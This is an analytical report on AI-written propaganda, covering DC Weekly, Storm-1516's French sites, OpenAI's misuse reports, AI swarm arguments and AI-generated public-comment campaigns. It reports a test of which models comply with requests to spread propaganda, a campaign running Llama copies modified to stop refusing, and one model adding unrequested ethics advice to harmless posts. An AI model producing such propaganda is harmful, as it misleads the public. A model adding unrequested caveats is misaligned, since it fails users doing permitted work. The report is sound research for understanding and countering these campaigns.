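Musser's model covers only the cost of writing. He notes that a large network of fake accounts often costs more to maintain than its posts cost to produce. A campaign also needs websites that look genuine, readers, and ways to avoid exposure.

Opening an account is cheap in some countries. Platforms normally require new users to enter a code sent to a phone number, and vendors sell access to numbers for this purpose. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports that in the year to July 2025 this access cost an average of $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in the United Kingdom, but $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers have to show photo ID. In the 30 days before national elections, prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp.

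Failed registrations raise the cost, just as unusable drafts do. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and more than 90% with another. At $0.26 per attempt and a 21% success rate, a working account costs about $1.24. That is still cheap, but a new account has no followers and the platform may soon delete it.

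The more a campaign spends on reaching readers, the smaller the share of its costs it can save with cheap text. Suppose it spends 50 cents on advertising for each person who reads an article (an invented figure). One article with 1,000 readers costs $560 if the freelancer writes it and about $503 if the model does, a saving of 10%. For 1,000 articles with ten readers each, the total falls 87%, from $65,000 to about $8,400. Cheap text therefore saves the largest share for a campaign that publishes many articles for small audiences, for example on local news sites or on pages meant to turn up in searches.

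Evidence on chatbots also suggests that attention is the larger expense. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated that persuading one voter with a chatbot would cost $48 to $74, including the cost of getting people to talk to it, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign methods. That is a modest saving, given that the chatbot writes its whole side of the conversation. They also judged ordinary methods much easier to use on a large scale.

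In their 2024 article on propaganda written by GPT-3, Goldstein and colleagues suggest that propagandists could put the money they save on writing into more credible fake accounts and into news sites that hide their links to a state. Cheap text could then increase a campaign's reach indirectly.

Machine-written text can also remove some causes of exposure. The 2023 report by Goldstein and colleagues describes the Inside Syria Media Center, a news site that Russian military intelligence ran under invented bylines. Its supposed journalists copied from each other, and an editor who had received one of their articles noticed the plagiarism and began to investigate. Peace Data's freelancers were also a risk, because some looked into who they were working for. A language model can write new text for each article, which avoids plagiarism, and can replace freelancers who might investigate their employer.

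The accounts and websites can still expose a campaign, whoever wrote the text. Buchanan and his colleagues therefore advised platforms to concentrate on fake accounts instead of checking whether a machine wrote each message. Olejnik found machine-written personas so consistent that their consistency could help investigators detect them.

Some organisers may avoid fake accounts. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) describes "cyborg propaganda", in which a central system writes thousands of different messages and real people post them from their own verified accounts. Vendors can sell such systems openly as tools for collective action. The organisers don't need to buy or disguise accounts, but they have to recruit real supporters and keep them posting.

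## Influence campaigns that publish machine-written articles

DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet, provides the best evidence of what happens when an influence campaign adopts a language model. In December 2023 the BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub revealed that the site belonged to a Russian campaign and that its journalists were fictional. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compares what the site published before and after its operators started using AI. The research team, which includes members of the Clemson hub, had downloaded a nearly complete archive before the site was exposed.

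The website DC Weekly published more than a dozen false stories, largely about corruption in Ukraine, and made them look like American journalism. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated a claim that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. The site's thousands of other articles probably served mainly to make it look genuine, and most of the evidence that it used AI comes from them.

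### DC Weekly before and after AI

Until 20 September 2023 the operators copied articles word for word, mostly from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, and The Gateway Pundit, a far-right American website. They changed little except the name of the source. From that day the wording was new, but Wack and colleagues could still match many articles to Fox News or Russian state media reports from the same day that had the same facts, quotations and pictures. One of the first new articles included a statement that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it and that its views were not necessarily those of Fox News. A language model almost certainly wrote the article, though it may have been a later one than GPT-3, since models sometimes give the wrong name for themselves.

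The analysis covers 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. The table compares subject scores for June and October. Each score, from 0 to 1, is a classifier's average confidence that an article deals with the subject.

| Measure | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Daily output, relative to the busier period before the switch | 1 | 2.4 |
| Mixture of topics within an article | 0.29 | 0.45 |
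| Guns | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Crime | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| International news | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| US domestic news | 0.57 | 0.39 |

Output had dropped sharply in the two months before the switch. Wack and colleagues therefore used the busier months before the drop as their baseline, which avoids exaggerating the increase.

A likely explanation for the increase is that AI gave DC Weekly's operators more material to use. Previously they needed articles that already had the slant they wanted, and only a few partisan sites supplied them. With a model, they could take an article from Fox News, or translate one from Russian, and add the slant. The model also scored incoming stories for importance, which may have made choosing them faster. Savings on writing can't explain the increase, because DC Weekly had no writers to replace and copying an article is less work than having a model rewrite it.

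The evidence that the site covered a wider range of topics is weaker than it looks. Wack and colleagues had software estimate how much of each article belonged to each of 28 topics, then calculated the entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the article that belongs to topic i. With natural logarithms, an article about one topic scores 0, and one split 83% to 17% between two topics scores about 0.46. The average rose by 55%, from 0.29 to 0.45. But this measures the mixture within each article, not the range across the site. A site with 500 articles only about football and 500 only about war would average 0. The change of sources is better evidence that the range widened.

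To test whether the AI articles were less persuasive, the researchers randomly selected ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and showed them to 880 Americans. Articles from both periods increased agreement with their main claims. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could be due to chance. Ratings of the website's credibility differed by only 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1. The reported p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.036, so a difference of more than 0.05 is unlikely.

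That margin accounts for the choice of participants but not the choice of articles, so ten different articles from each period might have given another result. Stafford's objection to Goldstein's experiment, that people may simply say yes, also applies here, because the question was whether participants agreed "with the author of the piece".

### Other possible causes

Wack and colleagues compared one website before and after its operators switched to AI. The difference measures the effect of AI only if nothing else relevant changed at the same time. But the operators chose when to switch, and they may also have hired staff, received more money or finished an overhaul that had slowed the site during the summer. Wack and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out such internal changes.

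The change of sources may by itself explain why the site wrote more about crime and guns, if Fox News covers them more than the earlier sources did. The news also changed, as Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October, less than three weeks after the switch. The researchers adjusted for mentions of Israel and Ukraine and still found that the site wrote more about guns and crime, but this adjustment would not remove the effect of the mass shooting in Lewiston, Maine, on 25 October.

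It is fairly certain that the operators published much more after adopting AI. It is unclear how much of the increase AI caused, because there was no similar site that kept copying articles to compare with.

### Notes left in published articles

A few of DC Weekly's articles contained notes from the model to its operators. In one, the model wrote that the article favoured Republicans and Donald Trump and portrayed Democrats and Joe Biden negatively, as instructed. In another, it gave a Fox News report about alleged abuses at the US tax agency a score of 75 and explained why the report was important. Probably nobody read these articles before publication, since an editor would surely have deleted the notes.

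The site's output also suggests that the operators did little editing. Given the total number of articles and the 2.4-fold increase, the site must have published roughly 160 to 190 a day after the switch, depending on how far output had fallen in the summer. Reviewing them all at nine minutes each, as in the earlier cost example, would take 24 to 29 hours a day, which would require three or four people working eight-hour shifts every day of the week.

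But the fact that only a few articles contained notes doesn't tell us whether anybody read the rest:

share of published articles with a note = share of drafts with a note × share of notes that nobody removes

A low figure could mean that editors removed most of the notes or that the model rarely wrote any. A more recent collection of French propaganda allows a rough estimate of this.

### Storm-1516's French websites

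Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026), in *Propaganda Forensics*, collected 2,646 French articles, dated December 2024 to December 2025, from 84 websites that imitated news outlets. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, and Insikt Group, the research arm of the security company Recorded Future, had attributed the websites to a pro-Russian campaign known as Storm-1516. The researchers compared these articles with 2,385 human-written articles on similar subjects from the French press group SIPA Ouest-France.

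The strongest evidence of machine generation was again text that the model had left behind. Icard and colleagues used another language model to search for it and found 238 cases, on 50 of the 84 websites:

- In 115 articles, the model commented on its instructions or on the source text.
- In 81, mostly on one website, it claimed an identity such as an expert with over 30 years of experience.
- In 42, it slipped into English.

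The researchers did not check these counts against human judgments, so they are approximate.

About 4.3% of the articles contained the model's comments on its instructions. If human editors had caught nine out of ten such comments, the model would have had to write them in more than 40% of its drafts. It seems more likely that nobody read most of the articles, although a small model with complicated instructions might comment that often.

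One published article, based on a text about the financier and sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, included the model's report on how well it had followed a list of ten instructions. According to the report, the model had removed references to other media, condemned President Macron and Zelensky, and described Vladimir Putin positively. An instruction about French economic problems was marked as not applicable because the source text had not mentioned the economy, but the model reportedly added a related criticism anyway.

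These instructions match differences between the two collections. About 11% of sentences in the campaign's articles contained quotations, compared with 32% in the ordinary press. The campaign's articles were also vaguer, more subjective and more negative, and grew more negative towards the end. But the two collections differ in purpose as well as authorship, as Icard and colleagues acknowledge, so human propagandists might write the same way.

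Repetition is also weak evidence of machine writing. Nearly 10% of the campaign's articles shared more than half of their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5% of the press articles. The campaign therefore recycled text, but people can do that too, as DC Weekly did when it copied all its articles before adopting AI.

### Tracing the model

Insikt Group had concluded that the campaign ran its own copies of Meta's Llama 3, modified to stop them refusing requests. Icard and colleagues tested this with RAIDAR, a method that relies on the fact that language models asked to rewrite a text tend to change it less if it was machine-written than if it was human-written.

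The researchers had seven models rewrite the articles in both collections, with seven prompts, and compared each rewrite with its original using a similarity score based, like Röttger's, on Levenshtein distance. If a Llama model wrote the propaganda, Llama's rewrites should change it less than they change the press articles.

All three Llama models that Insikt Group had named did so, but so did a model from Mistral, which showed the largest difference, and another model derived from it. Google's Gemma showed the opposite pattern, and Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, showed no significant difference. The campaign may also have used Mistral models, or the method may be detecting something that Llama and Mistral models have in common.

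The effect was also small. Whether an article came from the campaign or the press explained only about 2% of the variation between articles in average similarity. Some of that 2% may be due to style, because the test included no French propaganda known to be human-written. The evidence from the notes that a model wrote the articles is much stronger than the evidence from the rewriting test about which model it was.

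### Which models will help

Models from the Llama and Mistral families, which the campaign may have used, mostly complied when Quelle and colleagues tested 17 models in July 2026. The claims for those tests came from a system that collects about a million items a week from outlets and accounts linked to Russia, China and Iran. A model rates how harmful each claim would be if it were false and many people believed it. The researchers exclude claims that a fact-checking model labels true and sample 50 harmful ones from the rest.

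Each tested model gets four requests to write a social media post supporting a claim. They range from a plain request to one that asks the model to act as a news influencer or a campaigner. None mentions propaganda or where the claim came from. Another model classifies each response by whether it repeats the claim intact, makes it worse, weakens it or leaves it out. Its ratings matched those of human raters on the main result 92.3% of the time.

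The table shows seven of the models. The first column gives the share of responses that repeated the propaganda claim intact or made it worse, and the second gives the share that made it worse. The other columns show how often the models wrote posts supporting harmless political facts and well-documented criticisms of China.

| Model | Spread propaganda claim | Made it worse | Harmless facts | Criticism of China |
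|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.0% | 1.1% | 70% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13.2% | 0.5% | 70% | 83% |
| Kimi K3 | 25.3% | 0.7% | 88% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5% | 0.0% | 95% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 66.6% | 4.2% | 96% | 18% |
| GLM 5.2 | 75.6% | 6.1% | 99% | 92% |
| Ministral 14B | 90.7% | 62.2% | 96% | 98% |

Haiku's low rate on propaganda is partly due to general caution. It often added unrequested advice about journalism ethics to posts on harmless facts, such as Paris hosting the 2024 Olympics, and the judge counted this as weakening the claim. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a post every time, but removed most of the harmful content in 35.4% of responses. Ministral, by contrast, usually added invented details to the original claim.

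The Chinese models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash rarely supported criticisms of China, even well-documented ones. Some of their refusals to spread propaganda may therefore be political censorship. GLM 5.2, which is also Chinese, showed little sign of this.

Plain requests worked best on average, so an operator doesn't need special skill to get a model's help. All the prompts were in English, and Quelle and colleagues expect models to comply more often in other languages.

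Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, tested machine-written news articles as well as fake accounts, posts and replies. They gave 13 older models 2,200 requests for false stories about British elections and politicians. Most models broadly complied, and the few that refused also turned down harmless requests about elections. In experiments, 2,340 participants failed to recognise the machine-written material more than half the time for almost every model released since 2022.

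### Why campaigners use AI

Around the 2024 elections in Taiwan and India, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed 72 people close to political campaigns about what AI was useful for (*Generative Propaganda*, 2025). The interviewees in Taiwan were fact-checkers, officials and others who try to counter propaganda. Those in India also included influencers and political consultants who produce campaign material.

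One reason the campaigns used ChatGPT was to vary their posts. An Indian influencer explained that when many accounts post similar captions, fact-checkers notice and conclude that somebody has paid for them. ChatGPT supplied a greater range of words and ideas than a hired writer. The campaigns still paid people to do the posting because labour in India was cheap, so avoiding detection seems to have mattered more to them than saving on wages.

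DC Weekly may have had the same motive. Before the switch, anyone could find the original of an article by searching for a sentence from it, but afterwards such searches found nothing.

Language was another reason. Ritwick Shrivastav, a consultant from northern India, said AI translation let him work anywhere in the country because he could understand messages from local staff. In Taiwan, fact-checkers used to recognise propaganda from mainland China by mistakes in converting simplified Chinese characters to the traditional ones used in Taiwan, but AI makes those mistakes less common. Ethan Tu, founder of the research organisation Taiwan AI Labs, described suspicious accounts that argued fluently in both Chinese and English.

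Most of these campaigners were not mainly trying to deceive people. Indian creators often made their AI images obviously artificial, partly because they feared lawsuits and damage to their reputations. Shrivastav said that people who understood the message of a cartoonish picture did not care whether it was real. In Taiwan, the main concern was that large amounts of material, true or false, would crowd out other views.

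Daepp and colleagues did not interview any producers of propaganda in Taiwan, so the motives reported there are the ones their opponents inferred. Most of the examples were also posts, pictures and videos rather than articles. But new wording and easy translation are just as useful for articles, and OpenAI has found campaigns using its models for both.

### Articles planted in real news outlets

AI companies see part of what influence campaigns do because some campaigns use their models. Quelle and colleagues cite reports by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as evidence that the companies increasingly document misuse by states. OpenAI's reports describe several campaigns that published long articles. The reports grade the campaigns' reach on the Breakout Scale, from 1 to 6. In Category 2, material appeared on several platforms but did not reach real communities. In Category 3, there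 are some signs that it reached them, and in Category 4, mainstream media carried it.

| Campaign | Where articles appeared | Reach reported by OpenAI | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsored Discontent (China) | News sites, mainly in Peru, Mexico and Ecuador | Widely read sites; readership of the articles unknown | 4 |
| No Bell (Russia) | African news sites | Largest Facebook page had about 3,000 followers | Low 4 |
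| Trolling Stone (several countries) | Fake news pages and some Argentine news sites | Under ten reactions to a typical Facebook post | Low 4 |
| Stop News (Russia) | The campaign's own fake news sites | 172 followers on its main X account; at most four reposts | 2 |

OpenAI's *Operation "Sponsored Discontent"* (2025) describes how a campaign probably based in China used ChatGPT to translate Chinese articles into Spanish and expand them. The articles criticised the United States over issues such as homelessness, drug use and political violence. Latin American news sites often published them the same day, which left little time for editing. At least one was labelled "sponsored", and the operators translated references to receipts from a news organisation, so they may have paid for space instead of persuading an editor that the articles were good.

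More work went into the articles of the campaign that OpenAI calls No Bell. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a user who was probably in Russia used ChatGPT to write commentary praising Russia and criticising Ukraine and the West. The user also entered edits and detailed feedback in Russian, which they said came from their manager. Many of the articles appeared under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a researcher with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found his byline on 53 articles but no credible evidence that he exists. His photograph matched that of a law student in St Petersburg.

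Some of the editing was meant only to hide the use of AI. In one article published on a Ghanaian site, somebody had removed the dashes, which readers often associate with AI, leaving a garbled sentence.

According to the Nigerian newspaper Vanguard, one of South Africa's largest media companies published Godsin's work as serious analysis, and other African outlets and the news portal MSN republished it. But Russia could do this without AI. *Umbrae Ex Machina*, a study by Graphika, a company that investigates online influence, traces Russia's use of fake reporters and experts in African media back to at least 2021.

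The difference between No Bell and DC Weekly suggests that campaigns edit more when an outside editor has to accept the article. A newspaper may reject an article that still contains the model's notes, while a campaign that owns the website can publish articles without reading them. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on a few cases, and Sponsored Discontent shows that campaigns may also be able to pay to get an article published.

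Trolling Stone defended Konstantin Rudnev, a Russian whom Argentine authorities had arrested as an alleged cult leader. The campaign had no obvious connection to a state. Its operators were in several countries, and those in Pakistan had links to a business that runs such campaigns for hire. The campaign fits the forecast by Goldstein and colleagues that AI would help smaller clients and the firms that serve them.

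### Campaigns that still use human text

Some recent campaigns used AI for other jobs and took their articles from elsewhere. In August 2026 OpenAI reported on the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel that operators in Russia promoted. OpenAI sampled 36 articles from the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of other people's work, sometimes under the wrong author's name. The operators used ChatGPT for social media posts about the site. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, the institute disputed press coverage of OpenAI's findings but did not address UNICEF's denial that the two were partners.

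On 8 October 2026 OpenAI described a Russian campaign that ran a fake research centre in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that much of its published material was original research by local staff, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Peace Data had used freelancers in the same way six years earlier. An organisation that wants to look like a research centre may find real research worth paying for.

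An Iranian campaign that OpenAI exposed the same day did place articles in the press. It published nearly 100 under the names of seven invented Western journalists, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026), and posted more after the war with the United States began.

OpenAI's cases are not a representative sample of influence campaigns. The company can investigate only people who use its own models, so it would have missed the French websites if they ran on downloaded copies of Llama. For example, its February 2026 report describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it.

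### How many people the articles reached

The most direct evidence on reach comes from posts on X by a Russian network called Rybar. OpenAI found that one prompt had produced seven posts, six of which appeared on different accounts. An account with more than 600,000 followers got over 150,000 views for its post, while one with 827 followers got 57 views. The posts were worded differently, so the comparison is imperfect, but an account's existing audience probably mattered much more than the text.

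The same should apply to articles, since a newspaper already has readers, unlike a new website. OpenAI's review of the Russian and Iranian campaigns in October supports this. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), campaigns that placed stories in established outlets appeared to reach more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts. The operators also told their superiors that one story had drawn a response from a member of the European Parliament. Such claims need outside confirmation, because operators whose jobs depend on results have a reason to exaggerate them.

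Investigators can also be misled by where an article appears. OpenAI first put Stop News in Category 3, largely because British websites seemed to have agreed to carry its material. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) lowered this to Category 2 after VIGINUM and other researchers found that the campaign had probably exploited technical flaws to add the material without the owners' knowledge.

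Even a correct grade doesn't measure how many people read an article. If a newspaper with a million readers published an article that only 50 of them opened, the article would still count as Category 4. OpenAI could not measure how many people read the Spanish articles from Sponsored Discontent, but the newspapers that ran them could find out from their own page-view figures.

Some campaigns may not depend on human readers. Quelle and colleagues cite research on Pravda, a Moscow-based network of about 150 web domains that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day. Some researchers suspect its purpose is to get pro-Russian claims into the text that AI companies use to train their models, and so into chatbots' answers.

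## Does cheap persuasive text change public opinion? The argument step by step

A machine-written article can move the people who read it by a few points. For such articles to change what a whole country thinks, five things have to be true:

1. Persuasive text is now cheap.
2. It will reach many people.
3. Those who read it will change their minds.
4. The change will last.
5. Opposing messages will not cancel it.

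Apart from the price, these are all matters of degree, so we can multiply them:

average shift = share of people reached × effect on a reader × share of the effect that lasts × share that opposing messages leave intact

Suppose that 1% of a population reads an article, that it moves each reader by 7 points on a scale from 0 to 100, that 40% of the effect lasts, and that nobody argues back. The average shift is

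0.01 × 7 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.028 points

Seven points is the top of the range found in experiments on short machine-written messages. The assumption that 40% of the effect lasts comes from research on conversations with chatbots, not articles. In Hackenburg's experiment, a static message kept about half of its effect after a month. Using that figure instead would make the average shift 0.035 points. With the original figures, the article would have to reach 36% of the population to move the average by one point.

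A shift of 0.028 points is small, but it could matter in a very close referendum. In a country with 10 million voters, it would mean that 100,000 people read the article and moved by a lasting 2.8 points. If their opinions follow a bell curve centred on the midpoint, with a standard deviation of 30 points, about 3,700 of them would cross from one side to the other. Pollsters would not detect this shift, because in a large country they would have to survey nearly 9 million people before the article appeared and as many again afterwards. When researchers find that a campaign had no detectable effect, they have ruled out a large effect but not one of this size.

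Researchers disagree about how far a real campaign could exceed these figures. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argue that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (published in *Science* in January 2026), argue that large groups of AI-controlled accounts could manipulate beliefs across whole populations.

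### Cheap text and scarce readers

Hardly anyone disputes that persuasive text is cheap, but Simon and colleagues object that misinformation was already cheap to produce before generative AI, and that a lot of it was already online, unnoticed. That seems right for a state with a large propaganda budget. The fall in price matters more to a small group that could once afford 16 articles and can now afford 290, but the group still has to find readers for each one.

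Simon and colleagues think demand, not supply, limits how much misinformation people consume. The average internet user sees very little of it. A small group of very active users consumes most of it. These users tend to distrust institutions or be strong partisans, and they can already find as much as they want. AI does not give people more time to read, so the new material mostly competes for the same attention. Even in Olejnik, Dong and colleagues' *IO Factory* (2026), a simulation of influence campaigns, a post has no effect until a simulated user sees it.

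Drawing on earlier research, Simon and colleagues also argue that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to tip the balance. The figure is so high because misinformation is rare. Suppose someone reads 100 reliable articles and two misleading ones a month. If AI makes reliable news 5% more appealing, she reads five more reliable articles. For her to read five more misleading ones, they would have to become 250% more appealing, an increase fifty times as large. This is a good reason to doubt that falsehood will crowd out the truth, but an influence campaign can succeed without doing that. If she reads two more misleading articles, both about next week's referendum, they could still influence her vote even though she also read 105 reliable ones.

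The argument about demand is weaker for opinion articles. An op-ed can be accurate and still persuade, and a newspaper that prints one gives it readers. Simon and colleagues themselves point out that most people get their news from a handful of popular outlets. But those outlets have limited space. The three leading American papers print perhaps 3,700 guest columns a year, and machine-written submissions do not increase that number. They can only change which columns editors choose and how many they reject.

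Schroeder and colleagues accept that past campaigns reached few people. When Russia's Internet Research Agency ran an operation on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and research found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They point out that the agency also wanted to spread uncertainty and distrust, so opinions and turnout are not the only measures of success. They also think that relying on human staff limited the agency, because people are expensive and slow to adjust.

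They define an AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals in different voices, adapt to how people react, and can work across platforms with little human oversight. Such agents could join a community, win followers there, and test many versions of a message to find the one that spreads.

This is the main point on which the two papers differ. Simon and colleagues mention in a footnote that chatbots might one day form relationships with people on social media and then feed them misinformation, but they leave this out of their argument because it was "entirely speculative" in 2023. It is less speculative now that AI agents can work for long periods in large teams. But an operator who can run a thousand convincing accounts still has to get people to follow them. Schroeder and colleagues describe the harms as conditional, and more likely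 where platforms reward coordinated messages and engagement over authenticity.

So far, the evidence supports the sceptics. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don’t Panic (Yet)*, looked back at the 2024 elections and concluded that the large effects many people had predicted did not happen, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. Daepp and colleagues also found fewer deceptive fakes in Taiwan and India than the people they interviewed had expected. They put more weight than Simon and colleagues do on legal and social restraints, which may not hold for a foreign government because it has little to fear from local courts. The models available to campaigns in 2024 were also much weaker than the models of 2026.

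Simon and colleagues also acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from rich democracies with competitive news media, and that they can't rule out a larger negative effect elsewhere.

### Changing minds, and keeping them changed

Simon and colleagues would expect smaller effects outside the laboratory than the 2 to 7 points typical of experiments, because people are hard to persuade and political advertising generally has small effects.

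Schroeder and colleagues argue that people adjust their opinions to those of their peers more than to evidence. If so, a single article matters less than many accounts that seem to have reached the same conclusion independently, which they call a synthetic consensus.

A small calculation shows why this could be powerful. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that a new tax will raise rents and that it won't. Suppose also that each person who says it will is 1.2 times as likely to say so if it is true, which makes each of them a weak source. Twenty independent people would multiply her odds by

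1.2²⁰ ≈ 38

and make her about 97% sure. If one operator runs all twenty accounts, they amount to a single weak source, and she should be only 55% sure. None of the twenty messages has to be well argued. She goes wrong by counting them as twenty.

Real readers do not calculate like this, and many discount what strangers say online. People will probably become somewhat more sceptical as they learn how much online text comes from machines. The effect of a whole swarm is also hard to test. Olejnik and colleagues simulated campaigns with up to 100,000 artificial agents, but they say their results do not estimate real-world persuasion. The mechanism is plausible, but the size of its effect is unknown.

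The durability of the effect is a smaller problem for a campaign than it first appears, because repeating a message costs almost nothing. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to stay active in a community for long periods. Suppose that an article adds 7 points, that the effect halves every month, and that the same person reads a new article each month. Just after each reading, the total effect approaches

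7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + … = 14 points

This probably overstates the effect of repetition, because the tenth article on a subject is likely to move a reader less than the first. Repetition also makes up for fading only if the campaign can already reach the same reader every month.

### When somebody answers

Opposing messages can work, but the type of message matters. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 participants in total. A misleading machine-written article influenced people's reasoning whether the researchers attributed it to a human or an AI. Warning people beforehand about AI as a source made them trust AI-generated information less in general, but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. Debunking the article's content afterwards reduced that influence, but only the warning and the debunking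 together removed it entirely.

The correction also has to reach the people who read the article. If a fully effective correction reaches 30% of them, the average shift in the earlier example falls only from 0.028 to about 0.020 points. People who read a newspaper's op-ed may well see the reply the next day, but followers of a fake account probably won't see a correction.

The honest side could use AI as well, and Simon and colleagues expect AI to improve reliable journalism too. But Schroeder and colleagues doubt that well-meaning swarms could cancel out malicious ones, for two reasons. Platforms often reward outrage, fear and group identity, which manipulators exploit more readily. And people who care about honesty can't use the impersonation and deception that make malicious swarms effective. The point about deception is persuasive for a contest between honest and dishonest campaigners,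 but in many political disputes both sides have supporters who are willing to cheat.

### A false impression of what the public thinks

A campaign can also affect policy without changing anyone's opinion on the issue, by using mass letters and comments to give officials a false impression of what the public thinks. The audience may then be a single legislator or a board of a dozen people, so reaching it is hardly a problem.

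Letters have influenced politicians partly because they take effort. Someone who spends an evening writing to a legislator presumably cares about the subject, and the legislator may assume that others who didn't write feel the same. Language models make letters unreliable evidence of public concern, because people who care only a little can send letters as long and fluent as those from people who care a lot, and one person can send thousands.

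In 2020 Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University tested whether legislators' offices would notice that an email was machine-written. Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* describes the experiment. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, and the researchers trained GPT-3 on these letters to write new ones. They then sent 32,398 emails, some written by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 American state legislators. They counted the replies, reasoning that a busy office would not answer an obviously robotic message.

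GPT-3's emails got replies only about 2 percentage points less often than the students' emails. Reply rates were nearly identical on gun control and health policy. GPT-3 did slightly better on education, though the difference could be due to chance, and about 4 points worse on policing, reproductive rights and taxes.

Some of GPT-3's emails looked suspicious. One introduced its author as Rebecca Johnson, "a single father raising a daughter", and at least one legislator noticed the mismatch. A current model would rarely make that mistake.

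The experiment shows that a machine-written letter could pass as a constituent's, but it is weaker evidence that such letters influence legislators. An office may reply to a letter and then forget about it, and each legislator received only four or five emails, far too few to suggest widespread public feeling.

### Two comment campaigns

In 2026 the European Commission asked the public about stricter rules for tobacco and related products such as vapes. It received more than 80,000 responses, whereas 97% of such consultations get fewer than 1,000. The Dutch broadcasters NOS and Pointer ran about 65,000 of them through the AI detector Pangram. *Philip Morris rejects press claims it ‘rigged’ the EU tobacco consultation* (Torbidoni, 2026) reports that the detector rated 35% as written by AI, and 71% of the 786 from the Netherlands. DutchNews' *Philip Morris used AI to generate public opposition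 to EU rules* puts the overall share at about 30%.

The broadcasters traced most of the Dutch responses to a tool from the tobacco company Philip Morris International. Yellow posters in tobacco shops carried a QR code and the slogan "Your Voice Your Choice". The code led to a few multiple-choice questions, and the tool then wrote a first-person statement that the user could send to the Commission.

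*Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* (2026), by France's National Committee Against Smoking, adds that, according to the investigation, only one of the eleven "important aspects" users could select supported stricter rules. The tool also put anti-regulation points that users had never picked into at least 50 responses. The committee campaigns against the tobacco industry, but others could check these specific claims.

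Philip Morris replied that users had full control, since they could edit the text and decide whether to send it. It accused its critics of trying to silence thousands of citizens. This defence has some merit, because many people who buy tobacco or vapes must oppose the new rules, and they have as much right to respond as a lung specialist. But the ability to edit is a weak safeguard. In Röttger's experiments, people changed less than a quarter of the AI paragraphs that were supposed to state their own opinions. The responses may therefore be good evidence that their senders disliked the proposals, but poor evidence of why, or of how many people would have objected without the posters.

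The Commission condemned the "alleged attempts by the tobacco industry" and announced that it would take AI campaigns into account when weighing the responses. The Dutch advertising watchdog later ruled that the campaign broke the country's ban on tobacco advertising, as DutchNews' *Philip Morris rebuked over AI campaign against EU tobacco rules* reports. British American Tobacco and other manufacturers also used a similar tool, according to *Motie van het lid Synhaeve c.s.*, a motion that the Dutch MP Synhaeve proposed in June 2026.

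An American case is more clearly connected to a decision, but AI's role in it is uncertain. In June 2025 the board of Southern California's air quality agency voted 7–5 against rules that would have encouraged people to replace gas heaters with electric ones. The board had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules, while most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, traced the comments to CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for political campaigns. Public affairs consultant Matt Klink had hired the company.

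Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that CiviClick's chief executive has since denied using AI in this campaign. The more serious question is whether the people named on the comments sent them. Agency staff contacted 172 of them, and five replied. Two confirmed their letters and three knew nothing about them. Even if the five were a random sample, the true share of disowned letters could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They probably weren't random, because someone who finds a stranger's letter under her name has more reason to reply. Several messages from supposedly different people also came from the same CiviClick address.

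Agency insiders thought the comments had almost certainly influenced the vote, and Klink claimed in a sponsored article that they "made a massive difference in turning the tide". A consultant has an obvious reason to say so. The board also had other reasons to hesitate. A federal prosecutor had threatened to sue, and almost 40 local governments opposed the rules. State lawmakers have asked California's attorney general to investigate, as CleanTechnica's *California lawmakers urge attorney general to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) reports. ("Astroturf", after the artificial grass, means fake grassroots support.)

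Whatever the investigators find, the campaign had an easier task than persuading the public. To win, it had to affect the votes of a few board members. Its 20,000 comments represented at most about 0.1% of the 17 million people whose air the agency regulates.

### How much does the text matter?

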